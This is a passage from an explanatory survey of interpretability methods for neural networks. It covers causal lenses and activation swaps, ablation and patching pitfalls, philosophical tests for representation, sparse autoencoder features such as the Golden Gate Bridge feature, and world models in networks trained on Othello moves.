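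To read a vector, the method multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual conversion from a final vector to token probabilities, which produces a ranked list of tokens. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication and works well in late layers but less well in early ones.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the method finds "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The method also assigns each token a direction at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the correct answer for the new concept 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller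 Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" direction might contain some of the answer "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests the model uses the concept before it works out the answer.

Another of their experiments shows that a network can use the same information for one task but not another. They gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, including one in Spanish, and set it four kinds of task. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the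 text. Researchers who claim that a network uses some information therefore need to specify what it uses the information for. They can't establish this just by reading the lens, even one based on causal effects, because the average effect over a thousand prompts may differ from the effect in a particular case.

The lens can also miss information that the network uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it can break them at about the right place, so it must keep track of the line's length. Across eleven passages, the lens showed almost no numbers during this task, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens, and the swap changed one answer from 46 to 65.

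Gurnee and colleagues also note that the lens has directions only for concepts with a single-token name, and that it lists concepts without showing how they relate. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise, and they cannot tell whether the lens fails there or those layers hold nothing the model could put into words. Swaps also fail often. When they replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in sixteen kinds of question, the model ranked the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words did particularly badly.

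The lens can show some intermediate results in arithmetic. While Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the lens's ranking in that order. A carry is harder to detect because the lens could show it only as a token such as "1" or "carry", and the model may encode it some other way. The main evidence comes from Anthropic's models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example on an open model.

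### Networks that compensate

Ablation can understate a part's role because the rest of the network may make up for its loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect in 2023, after they found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. If a part normally adds 10 points to the score of the correct answer and a later layer makes up 7 of them, ablating the part lowers the score by only 3. Barez and colleagues also cite redundant pathways as a reason why it is hard to establish that a part is strictly necessary.

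An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use what was removed. This objection applies less to the finding about phrase boundaries in BERT than to most, because Elazar and colleagues removed the information just before the word-prediction step, leaving few later parts to compensate.

Researchers can trace how an effect travels through a network by holding later layers at their original values, as Gurnee and colleagues did. For 90 prompts like the one about the spider, they found a direction for the unspoken concept without using the lens. They then split it into a component that lens directions could express, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small component changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they swapped the remainder again but kept the concept's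 lens directions at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore depended on later layers rebuilding the concept in the form that the lens detects. Similarly, holding a suspected backup fixed during an ablation would show how much of the ablation's effect the backup was hiding.

### Activations the network never produces

Suppose the adding network's activation along some direction is 1 when there is a carry and 0 when there is none. The average over all sums is 0.45, a value that no sum produces. If a researcher replaces the activation with this average, any errors could come from the missing information or from the way later layers handle a value they don't normally receive.

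Patching can combine values from normal runs in ways that do not normally occur. After a patch from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25, the activations encode last digits of 7 and 5 but no carry. A network that adds correctly never reaches this state by itself. The test needs such states, however, because it is meant to separate the effect of the carry from that of the digits.

Grant and colleagues (2025) call such states divergent representations and found that common interventions often produce them. Some divergence is harmless because it lies along directions that do not affect the network's behaviour. Divergence is a problem when it activates pathways that are dormant in normal use, because the output then reflects a mechanism that plays no part in the behaviour under study.

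A network may also turn an unnatural state into a more ordinary one. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and gradually varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to the activations for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Researchers therefore cannot assume that halving a change in an early layer will halve its effect.

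Random changes of the same size, like the random directions in the BERT experiment, show how much of an effect comes simply from disturbing the network. They are less useful for ruling out effects from dormant pathways, because a direction chosen for its effect on the output can activate a dormant pathway that a random direction would not.

### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can appear completely successful even when it works by activating a dormant pathway. Sutter and colleagues describe the intervention as using the network's null space, the directions that later layers ignore.

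A toy network with three units illustrates the problem. Unit $a$ is 1 when there is a carry and 0 otherwise, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. Unit $b$ would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 for every input. Unit $c$ is also 1 when there is a carry, and the network uses it. The output is $y = 2b + c$, which equals the carry when the network runs normally.

Patching the diagonal direction $\phi = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a sum with a carry, whose activations are $(1, 0, 1)$, into a sum without one, whose activations are $(0, 0, 0)$, gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. The output becomes $2 \times 0.5 + 0 = 1$, as if there were a carry. A patch in the opposite direction changes the output from 1 to 0. The recovery is perfect both times, although the patch leaves $c$, the only unit through which the network uses the carry, unchanged. This happens because $a$ differs between the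 two sums, and the patch turns that difference into a change in $b$, which affects the output.

Patching more of the network exposes the error in this example. Copying both $a$ and $b$ in full gives $(1, 0, 0)$, and the output stays at 0. A direction is suspect if patching it changes the output but patching all the units it is made of does not.

Wu and colleagues replied that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses the null space. For example, a different network might have only units $a$ and $b$, both of which are 1 when there is a carry and 0 otherwise, and an output that depends on $b$ alone. Patching along the diagonal then changes $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the state that the network itself produces for a carry. The change to $a$ does not affect the output, and the patch works through $b$, the unit that the network uses.

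Researchers can distinguish the two networks by checking whether the patched activations resemble ones that occur naturally. This check will miss some illusions, because the parasite features that Sutter and colleagues describe work through directions that are active when the network runs normally.

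## When an internal feature counts as a concept

Suppose a probe can read the carry from one direction in a network's activations, and patching that direction changes the network's answers as the carrying algorithm predicts. The network then has information about the carry and uses it. Many philosophers would say that it represents the carry only if its internal state can also be wrong about the carry. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but cannot be wrong about it. If someone sees smoke from a machine in a theatre and concludes that there is a fire, the error is in that person's conclusion, not in the smoke.

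### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this idea into experiments. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

1. The activations carry information about the property.
2. The system uses this information to perform its task.
3. The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

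A probe tests the first condition. Harding also uses probes for the other two, where they stand in for the network's later layers, because nobody knows exactly how those layers read the activations. A probe can stand in for them only if it predicts the property well and reads the activations in a way that the later layers plausibly could. She suggests training several such probes and requiring each result to hold for all of them.

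To test use, the researcher makes the probes less certain about the property and checks whether the network's output gets worse. If $h$ is the original vector, $a(h)$ the altered one and $g$ a probe, then every qualifying probe must satisfy

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty of the probe's prediction in bits. A probe that gives a carry a probability of 99% has an uncertainty of 0.08 bits. If the intervention lowers that probability to 70%, the uncertainty rises to 0.88 bits.

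The intervention must also leave other information intact, so probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before. Harding illustrates why with the sentence "The man with the children … at us", where BERT correctly ranks "waves" above "wave" to fill the gap. Suppose a researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT no longer ranks "waves" higher. This suggests that BERT used that information, unless the intervention also disrupted information about the sentence's grammatical structure. In that case, BERT may have failed because it could no longer match the verb to the right noun.

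According to Harding, amnesic probing, the method Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT, only approximates this test. It removes the information that linear probes can extract, so a nonlinear probe may still detect the property. It also removes that information completely, though the test only requires reducing it, and complete removal can damage other properties encoded along overlapping directions.

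### How to test for misrepresentation

A network with no information about carries cannot misrepresent them. It simply doesn't represent them. Misrepresentation requires activations that usually track the carry but indicate the wrong value for a particular sum. Harding's test is to correct that value and see whether the output improves. If $p$ is the true answer, the correction must bring every qualifying probe closer to it:

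$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, g(a(h))\big) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, g(h)\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far a prediction is from the truth. It equals $-\log_2$ of the probability the probe gives to the correct label when the truth is certain.

Suppose the adding network answers 81 to 27 + 64, and the probe assigns a 10% probability to a carry, for a log loss of 3.32 bits. The researcher changes the activations until the probe's probability rises to 80%, without changing the predictions of the probes for the four digits. This reduces the loss to 0.32 bits. If the answer changes to 91, the network had misrepresented the carry. If it stays at 81, the mistake probably has another cause. If the probe had found the carry from the start, the network had the right value and went wrong later.

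In Harding's example, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would correct the part of speech to "noun" in one component after another, looking for a component where the correction makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

Ordinary patching is not quite the same test, because it assumes that the network correctly represented the input that supplies the new activations. Harding suggests nudging the activations step by step instead, and penalising any side effects. After $k$ steps, the quantity to minimise is

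$$L(h_k) = L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p_Z,\, g_Z(h_k)\big) + \sum_{Y \neq Z} \lambda_Y \, L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(g_Y(h_0),\, g_Y(h_k)\big).$$

The first term is small when the probe for the property $Z$ gives the right answer. Each term in the sum grows as the probe for some other property $Y$ moves away from its original prediction, and $\lambda_Y$ sets that term's weight.

Because nobody can train probes for every other property, Harding recommends controlling for the ones that appear in a plausible explanation of the behaviour, and otherwise keeping the change to the activations small. If two properties almost always occur together, it may be impossible to change one without the other. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which of them the network represents.

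An output can also improve for the wrong reason, for instance through one of Sutter and colleagues' steering directions that add a constant to every result. Harding's first condition can rule out some of these cases, because activations along such a direction may not differ between sums with and without a carry, and a probe then could not decode the carry from them.

### Does a representation have to be able to fail?

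In Yetman's account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. These conditions leave out misrepresentation. Yetman argues that they are sufficient together, but takes no position on whether each is necessary.

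Yetman's standard example is a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A traveller uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets, not the ink. The map should also help with any journey across the city. Yetman therefore objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time, which makes it less useful for explaining behaviour in general. By Yetman's standard, a representation of the carry that helps the network complete "27 + 64 =" should also help it spot the error in someone else's sum.

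Yetman uses the same map to argue that misrepresentation should not be a criterion. A traveller who holds the map upside down will reliably get lost even if it is perfect. A map that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly will still work for a driver who stays on the highways. Errors in a representation can therefore occur without failures in behaviour, and vice versa.

These cases are a problem for Harding's experiment more than for her condition. The map can still misrepresent side streets that no one drives on, but correcting them would not improve the driving, so the experiment would miss the error. A negative result in Harding's test therefore does not show that a state is accurate, since the network may not have needed the faulty part for that input.

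Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also leave the condition out, but because they consider it redundant. Their subject is narrower: internal states that mark a sentence as true or false and so work somewhat like beliefs. A state of this kind can obviously mark a sentence wrongly. They propose four other standards, each of which a network can meet to some degree:

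- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about sentences on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it respects logic, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite values and a paraphrase gets the same value.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

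Earlier work by the same two researchers shows why accuracy is not enough. They retested probes that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023 to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true. The probes were more than 80% accurate on common facts when the data contained no negations. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the data included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even if the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth in the original data.

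A coherent feature may also track something other than truth, because being true and easy to verify online, or being believed by most Westerners, can satisfy much the same consistency checks. Uniformity, meaning that the same direction represents truth across different kinds of statements, would help rule out such substitutes, but Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against it. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities could differ between positive and negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity partly for practical reasons, since researchers who must search for a new direction for every subject cannot discover what a model believes about an unfamiliar subject.

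### Where the standard of correctness comes from

Harding's test assumes that the researcher already knows what a state is supposed to indicate. Suppose the state we call "carry" is active for 27 + 64, which has a carry, and also for 29 + 60, which does not. The state may have misrepresented the second sum, or it may have correctly represented that one of the last digits is large. We cannot tell which from the activations alone.

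*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) draws on a common view in philosophy that a state's history determines what it is supposed to do. Certain neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for responding to edges. If they fire when there is no edge, they fail at that function and so misrepresent. Learning can give states functions in the same way. If training strengthened a state in the adding network because it tracked carries and so improved the answers, its activity on 29 + 60, which has no carry, is an error.

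Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have states about the world, particularly models that developers fine-tune on human feedback. In this fine-tuning, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Their argument opposes the view that training rewards only the prediction of text, so that any such functions concern words rather than the world. They don't claim that these models understand anything.

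This view makes experiments harder, because they need evidence about training as well as about the finished network. Two networks with identical weights would respond identically to every intervention, but if one came from training and the other from a random number generator, on this view only the first would have states that can misrepresent. But the view explains what a misrepresentation test is meant to detect, which neither probes nor patching can do by themselves.

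### How sparse autoencoders find features

Researchers who use probes choose a property and then look for it. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of candidate features, and researchers then work out what each one stands for. The method is based on the superposition hypothesis, that a network encodes many more features than its vectors have entries. If so, the features have to share entries, which would explain why a single unit often responds to unrelated things.

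The autoencoder is a second network with two parts. An encoder converts an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies each strength by a direction that belongs to that feature and adds up the results to get $\hat h$, a reconstruction of $h$. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 \Big],$$

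the average over many activation vectors of the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Each direction usually has to have length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could evade the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

For example, let $\lambda = 0.5$. Three features with strengths 2, 1 and 1 reconstruct a vector perfectly, giving a loss of $0 + 0.5 \times 4 = 2$. One feature with strength 3 leaves a squared error of 0.4, giving a loss of $0.4 + 0.5 \times 3 = 1.9$. Training favours the single feature, although it reconstructs the vector less accurately. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features, with $k$ often set to 32 or more.

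This objective does not refer to concepts or to the network's output. A low loss means a few features at a time can reproduce the activations, which bears on Harding's first condition but not on the other two. To interpret a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what those texts have in common. They often have a language model do this because an autoencoder can have millions of features.

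### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature of this kind responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), after training autoencoders on a middle layer of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. It was one of about 34 million features in the largest autoencoder.

For a feature thought to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, specificity is how reliably the text concerns the bridge when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had another model rate how well texts matched the proposed meaning. The strongest activations almost all came from references to the bridge, while weaker ones also came from other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Sensitivity is how reliably the feature is active when the text concerns the bridge, and a highly specific feature can still miss most mentions. This feature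 responded to mentions in several languages and even to photographs, although the autoencoder used to find it was trained only on text. But Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure, because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the bridge.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" steered Claude 3 Sonnet by fixing its Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Later layers therefore respond to the feature in a way that fits its proposed meaning. The experiment reveals less about how the model normally uses the feature, because the value never gets that high without intervention. Better evidence would come from removing the feature while the model answers ordinary questions about the bridge, and checking that its answers about other landmarks stay the same.

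The steering experiment does not show whether the feature also passes Harding's misrepresentation test, which starts with a mistake that the model makes unaided. The steered model was wrong about itself, but the researchers had caused the error. Suppose instead that a model is given a photograph of Lisbon's red suspension bridge, which looks much like the one in San Francisco. The Golden Gate feature becomes active, and the model identifies the city as San Francisco. A researcher would then turn the feature down and keep other information about the picture, such as its colours and the shape of the bridge, unchanged. If the model then identified the city as Lisbon, the feature had misrepresented the bridge.

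If the model names Lisbon correctly while the feature is weakly active, the feature's activity may be an error that later layers ignore, or the feature may represent something broader, such as famous red bridges. The weak activations on other monuments are ambiguous in the same way. Specificity and steering are good evidence that the feature carries information and can influence the output. But they don't show whether its activity on other landmarks is a mistake, so they don't show that the feature passes Harding's third condition.

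### Objections to autoencoder features

One objection is that autoencoders find interpretable features even in networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights. As a control, they gave the trained models random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

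Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted words in new text activated the feature. In many settings, the explanations worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. Among the smallest models, the trained networks scored better, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A high interpretability score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

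Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differ in the kind of features they contain. They measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features become more abstract. In random models it tended to stay low, so their features mostly responded to one token or a few. A random network still passes on information about which word it has received, and a feature for a single word is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues claim only that the usual scores fail to distinguish the two kinds of model, not that autoencoders find nothing more in trained ones. The Golden Gate feature responds to several languages and to photographs, which is hard to explain if it only detects a single token.

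Another objection is that the list of features depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When autoencoders with about 131,000 features were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared between runs. They saw the same effect in three language models and several autoencoder designs, although autoencoders trained with the older L1 sparsity penalty were more stable than those that keep only the $k$ strongest features. They conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

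This result is stronger evidence against the list as a whole than against every feature on it. Barez and colleagues report that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur across runs, while rare ones vary. It is therefore reasonable to require that any particular feature recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee that features are reproducible, so good performance cannot replace this requirement.

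The sparsity penalty can also make a feature miss cases it should cover. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S which is inactive on "short". The autoencoder has a separate feature for "short", whose direction already includes part of the "starts with S" direction. Activating one feature instead of two lowers the penalty, so the general feature stays off, an effect called absorption. Researchers detect it by comparing the general feature with a probe for words that start with S, which would still respond to "short".

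Absorption makes misrepresentation harder to identify. The general feature fails to activate on "short", but the network may represent the word correctly, because its activations still contain the information. If so, turning the feature on should not improve the network's output, and the error is in the autoencoder's description of the network.

*AxBench* (2025) raises a more practical objection. In this benchmark of methods for making a model's answers express a chosen concept, simple baselines, including asking for the concept in the prompt, outperformed sparse autoencoders. This result matters for controlling models, but it is weaker evidence about how they represent concepts. A prompt can influence every layer of the network, while steering with a feature changes a single direction, so a feature could encode a concept accurately and still steer less well than a prompt.

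### What defenders claim in 2026

The steering result is now in dispute. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all. It uses AxBench's ratings on two layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B, with labels from several Stack Exchange forums. How well autoencoders steer therefore seems to depend on details of the method and the test. Even if they clearly outperformed the baselines, that would mainly support the claim that later layers respond to the features.

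Other defenders concede the point about control but say that autoencoders have a different purpose. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues, takes this position. An autoencoder is useful when nobody knows which properties to label, whereas someone who already wants to find the carry can train a probe with labelled sums.

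In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues also say that supervised methods may be more reliable for a known concept, and that researchers should present an autoencoder's features as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features. They recommend testing a feature's necessity, sufficiency and specificity, as with other parts of a network, before calling it a meaningful unit.

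They also want researchers to report how stable features are across random seeds and what fraction never activate, which can be 10% to 50% in a poorly tuned autoencoder. Some researchers now fine-tune the language model together with the autoencoder and force the feature directions to be nearly at right angles. This makes it easier to recover a unique set of features, but those features describe the altered model and may not describe the original.

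These checks all test whether the network uses a feature, but not whether the feature can be wrong. If a feature passes them, there is good reason to think the network uses it. Claiming that it represents the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than landmarks of a certain kind, also requires explaining which of its activations are mistakes.

### Concepts that combine

Concepts are also supposed to combine. Someone who has the concepts "grey" and "car" can think of a grey car, and the meaning of the combination depends on its parts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this central to his theory of concepts. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turned some of his criteria into four pass-or-fail tests for networks that classify images.

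They drew pictures of 18 made-up kinds of object with names such as "dax" and "blick". Each kind combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a clean or fuzzy outline. They tested five networks, three of which were pretrained on large collections of images. They used linear classifiers to predict the object's name, and separately its layout, shape and outline, from each network's final vector. Random guessing would name 5.6% of objects correctly.

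| Test | What the network has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Name objects by the properties that define them | About 98% correct |
| Types | Encode "vertical" in the same way for objects of different kinds | Near-perfect on familiar kinds, and about 75% on new kinds in the hardest setting |
| Modularity | Keep shape and outline readable after the removal of layout | Largely passed |
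| Causation | Lose the ability to tell apart objects that differ only in layout after the removal of layout | All five networks failed |

In a harder version of the grounding test, 99% of the training pictures of each kind of object had the same colour, so a network could have learned to name objects by colour. When the colours no longer matched, the three pretrained networks still named about 75% of the objects correctly, so the ease of the original test doesn't fully explain why the networks passed it.

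After Lovering and Pavlick removed the direction that encoded layout, the layout classifier did little better than guessing, but the classifier that named the objects could still distinguish layouts far better than chance. The parts of the concept "dax" were present and separable, yet the network's answer did not seem to depend on them. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the final vector may encode "oval and horizontal" separately from "oval" and "horizontal", and that the naming classifier uses only the combined encoding.

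The failure may also come from the method. The main results are for removing a single direction, whereas Elazar and colleagues removed dozens or hundreds from BERT. Other directions may still have encoded the layout. But when Lovering and Pavlick removed more directions, performance fell for all the properties, not just layout, which also counts as a failure. They stress that their tests evaluate the network together with the tools, and that a better removal method might give a different result.

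Lovering and Pavlick also looked for the missing causal link in earlier layers. If a network first identifies the parts and then combines them, it should recognise ovals before it recognises a dax, and it did. Its mistakes should also match, so that when it takes an oval for a rectangle, it names the corresponding rectangular object. In most of the networks, the mistakes on individual pictures hardly matched until the final layer. They consider this inconclusive, because a classifier that cannot tell ovals from rectangles may guess, and two classifiers that guess will disagree even if they rely on the same information.

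## When a network tracks the state of a world

The carry and the Golden Gate Bridge are single properties. A network's input can also come from something with many properties that change over time, such as a board game, a city or the events of a story. A network has a world model if it encodes the state of whatever produced its input. Researchers have used this term loosely, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think asking whether a network "understands" its input leads to confusion, so they proposed a definition that experiments can test.

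### The definition

Let $W$ be the possible states of the world and $X$ the network's possible inputs. An observation function $\alpha$ turns a state of the world into an input. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a living room and $\alpha$ is the camera. We can split the network in two at any layer. The first part, $f_1$, turns the input into activations in $Z$, and the second part, $f_2$, turns those activations into an output in $Y$.

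A world model $M$ is a simplified description of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The function $\varphi$ gives the correct description of each state of the world, and the function $g$ reads a description from the activations. The activations contain the world model if, for every state $w$,

$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w).$$

In the example, reading the robot's position from the activations has to give the same answer as finding it on the floor plan. Real networks make mistakes, so the two answers only have to match closely.

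Both $\varphi$ and $g$ must also be simple. If $g$ could be any function, it could compute the description itself, as an overly powerful probe does, and almost every network would contain a model of everything its input reveals. Researchers usually require $g$ to be linear. A person must at least be able to say what $\varphi$ computes. The definition covers only the current state of the world, so a network can meet it without being able to predict what an action would change.

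### Learned, emergent and causal

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add three conditions to exclude trivial cases.

A world model is learned if no function $h_X$ as simple as $g$ can read it directly from the input, with $h_X(x) = g(f_1(x))$ for every input $x$. This excludes a network whose input consists of counts of how often words occur near each other. These counts already contain a rough linear encoding of relations like the one between a country and its capital, so we learn nothing about the network by finding that relation in its activations. The carry also fails this condition if the input has a separate entry for each possible last digit, because a linear probe can read the carry from that input.

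A world model is emergent if no simple function $h_Y$ can recover it from the network's output, meaning that no such function satisfies $h_Y(f_2(z)) = g(z)$ for all activations $z$. Here $f_2$ maps activations to the output, and $g$ maps them to the state of the world. This criterion excludes a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative, whose middle layers encode the reviewer's opinion because the task requires it. The sentiment neuron meets the criterion because its network was trained to predict the next byte of text.

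It is causal if it predicts some varying aspect of the output. Let $a$ be a function that picks out this aspect, such as whether the generated text sounds positive. There must be a function $\varphi_2$ with

$$a\big(f_2(z)\big) = \varphi_2\big(g(z)\big),$$

and $a$ must not give the same result for every input. This excludes a network that encodes the world in one group of units while its later layers read only another group. If both groups carry the same information, the equation will still hold on ordinary inputs. Researchers therefore also have to test it on activations that no input produces, which means intervening.

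A world model is causally complete if it determines the whole output, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect this only in networks trained on artificial tasks. For general-purpose systems, they think the most we can hope for is a local world model, which meets the conditions for only some states of the world.

### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known test case is a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so the disc on a square can change colour many times in a game.

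In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next move in Othello. Each move was a token representing one of the 60 squares that are empty at the start, and nothing in the input described the board or the rules. One network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from championship games. The first network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games cannot explain the first network's low error rate, because a network trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had not seen.

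The researchers then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. These are the error rates at the best layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

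Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Adding a hidden layer to the probe reduced errors sharply on the trained networks but hardly at all on the untrained one, so the probe was not simply computing the board state by itself.

Some of this information fails the condition that the network must have learned it. As Li, Hopkins and colleagues note, a linear function of the moves can compute whether a square is occupied, because discs never leave the board. The colours are different because they depend on every capture so far. The board is also emergent. Many different boards allow the same legal moves, so nobody could reconstruct the board from a list of those moves.

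To test whether the network uses the board, the researchers changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They made these changes at the last move and repeated them at several layers. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original colour, much as other networks compensate for ablations.

They tested 2,000 such edits. For each altered board with $N$ legal moves, they counted the legal moves missing from the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves and the illegal moves included among them. The network averaged 0.12 errors on boards that can arise in a real game and 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors, respectively. The results on impossible boards are especially good evidence against memorisation, because the network could not have learned which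 moves usually follow those boards.

### Mine or theirs

Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear encoding in the same network, using a probe that classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). This linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate, while a linear probe for black and white never exceeded 75.0%.

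Describing discs as "mine" or "theirs" gives the same information as describing them as black or white, once we know whose turn it is. But a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "theirs" on White's turn, and no weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is can compute this, just as no weighted sum of two digits can tell whether they add up to an odd number. The "mine" or "theirs" description helps a network that has to find legal moves for whichever player is next, because the same rule then works for both colours.

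Edits also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the activations instead of adjusting them step by step. Changing the colour of a disc this way led to 0.10 errors on average, about as few as with the older method. Removing a disc led to 0.02, compared with 2.73 without an edit.

Under this definition, whether a network has a world model depends on which description $M$ and which class of functions the researcher chooses. With linear probes, this network has a model of the relative board but not of the black and white board. A negative result may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong description. A positive result depends less on this choice, particularly when edits confirm it. The finding also does not depend on one network, since Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained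 seven language models on Othello and found that they all encode the board's layout in similar ways.

### Shortcuts in the same network

Nanda and colleagues found that the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the board, which should not happen if the network always worked out the board first. This starts around the middle of the game and becomes more common towards the end. It also happens when the researchers require only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so the network may be able to use a rough rule about empty squares and their neighbours. Edits to the board still worked at this stage, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

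Narrow rules also help produce the encoding of the board. In 2024, researchers traced one unit that becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule does not apply elsewhere on the board, and when it is wrong, as it sometimes is, later layers have to correct it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports many units that follow such compact rules, and finds that intervening on them changes the network's predictions in predictable ways. Other parts of the computation are spread over many units.

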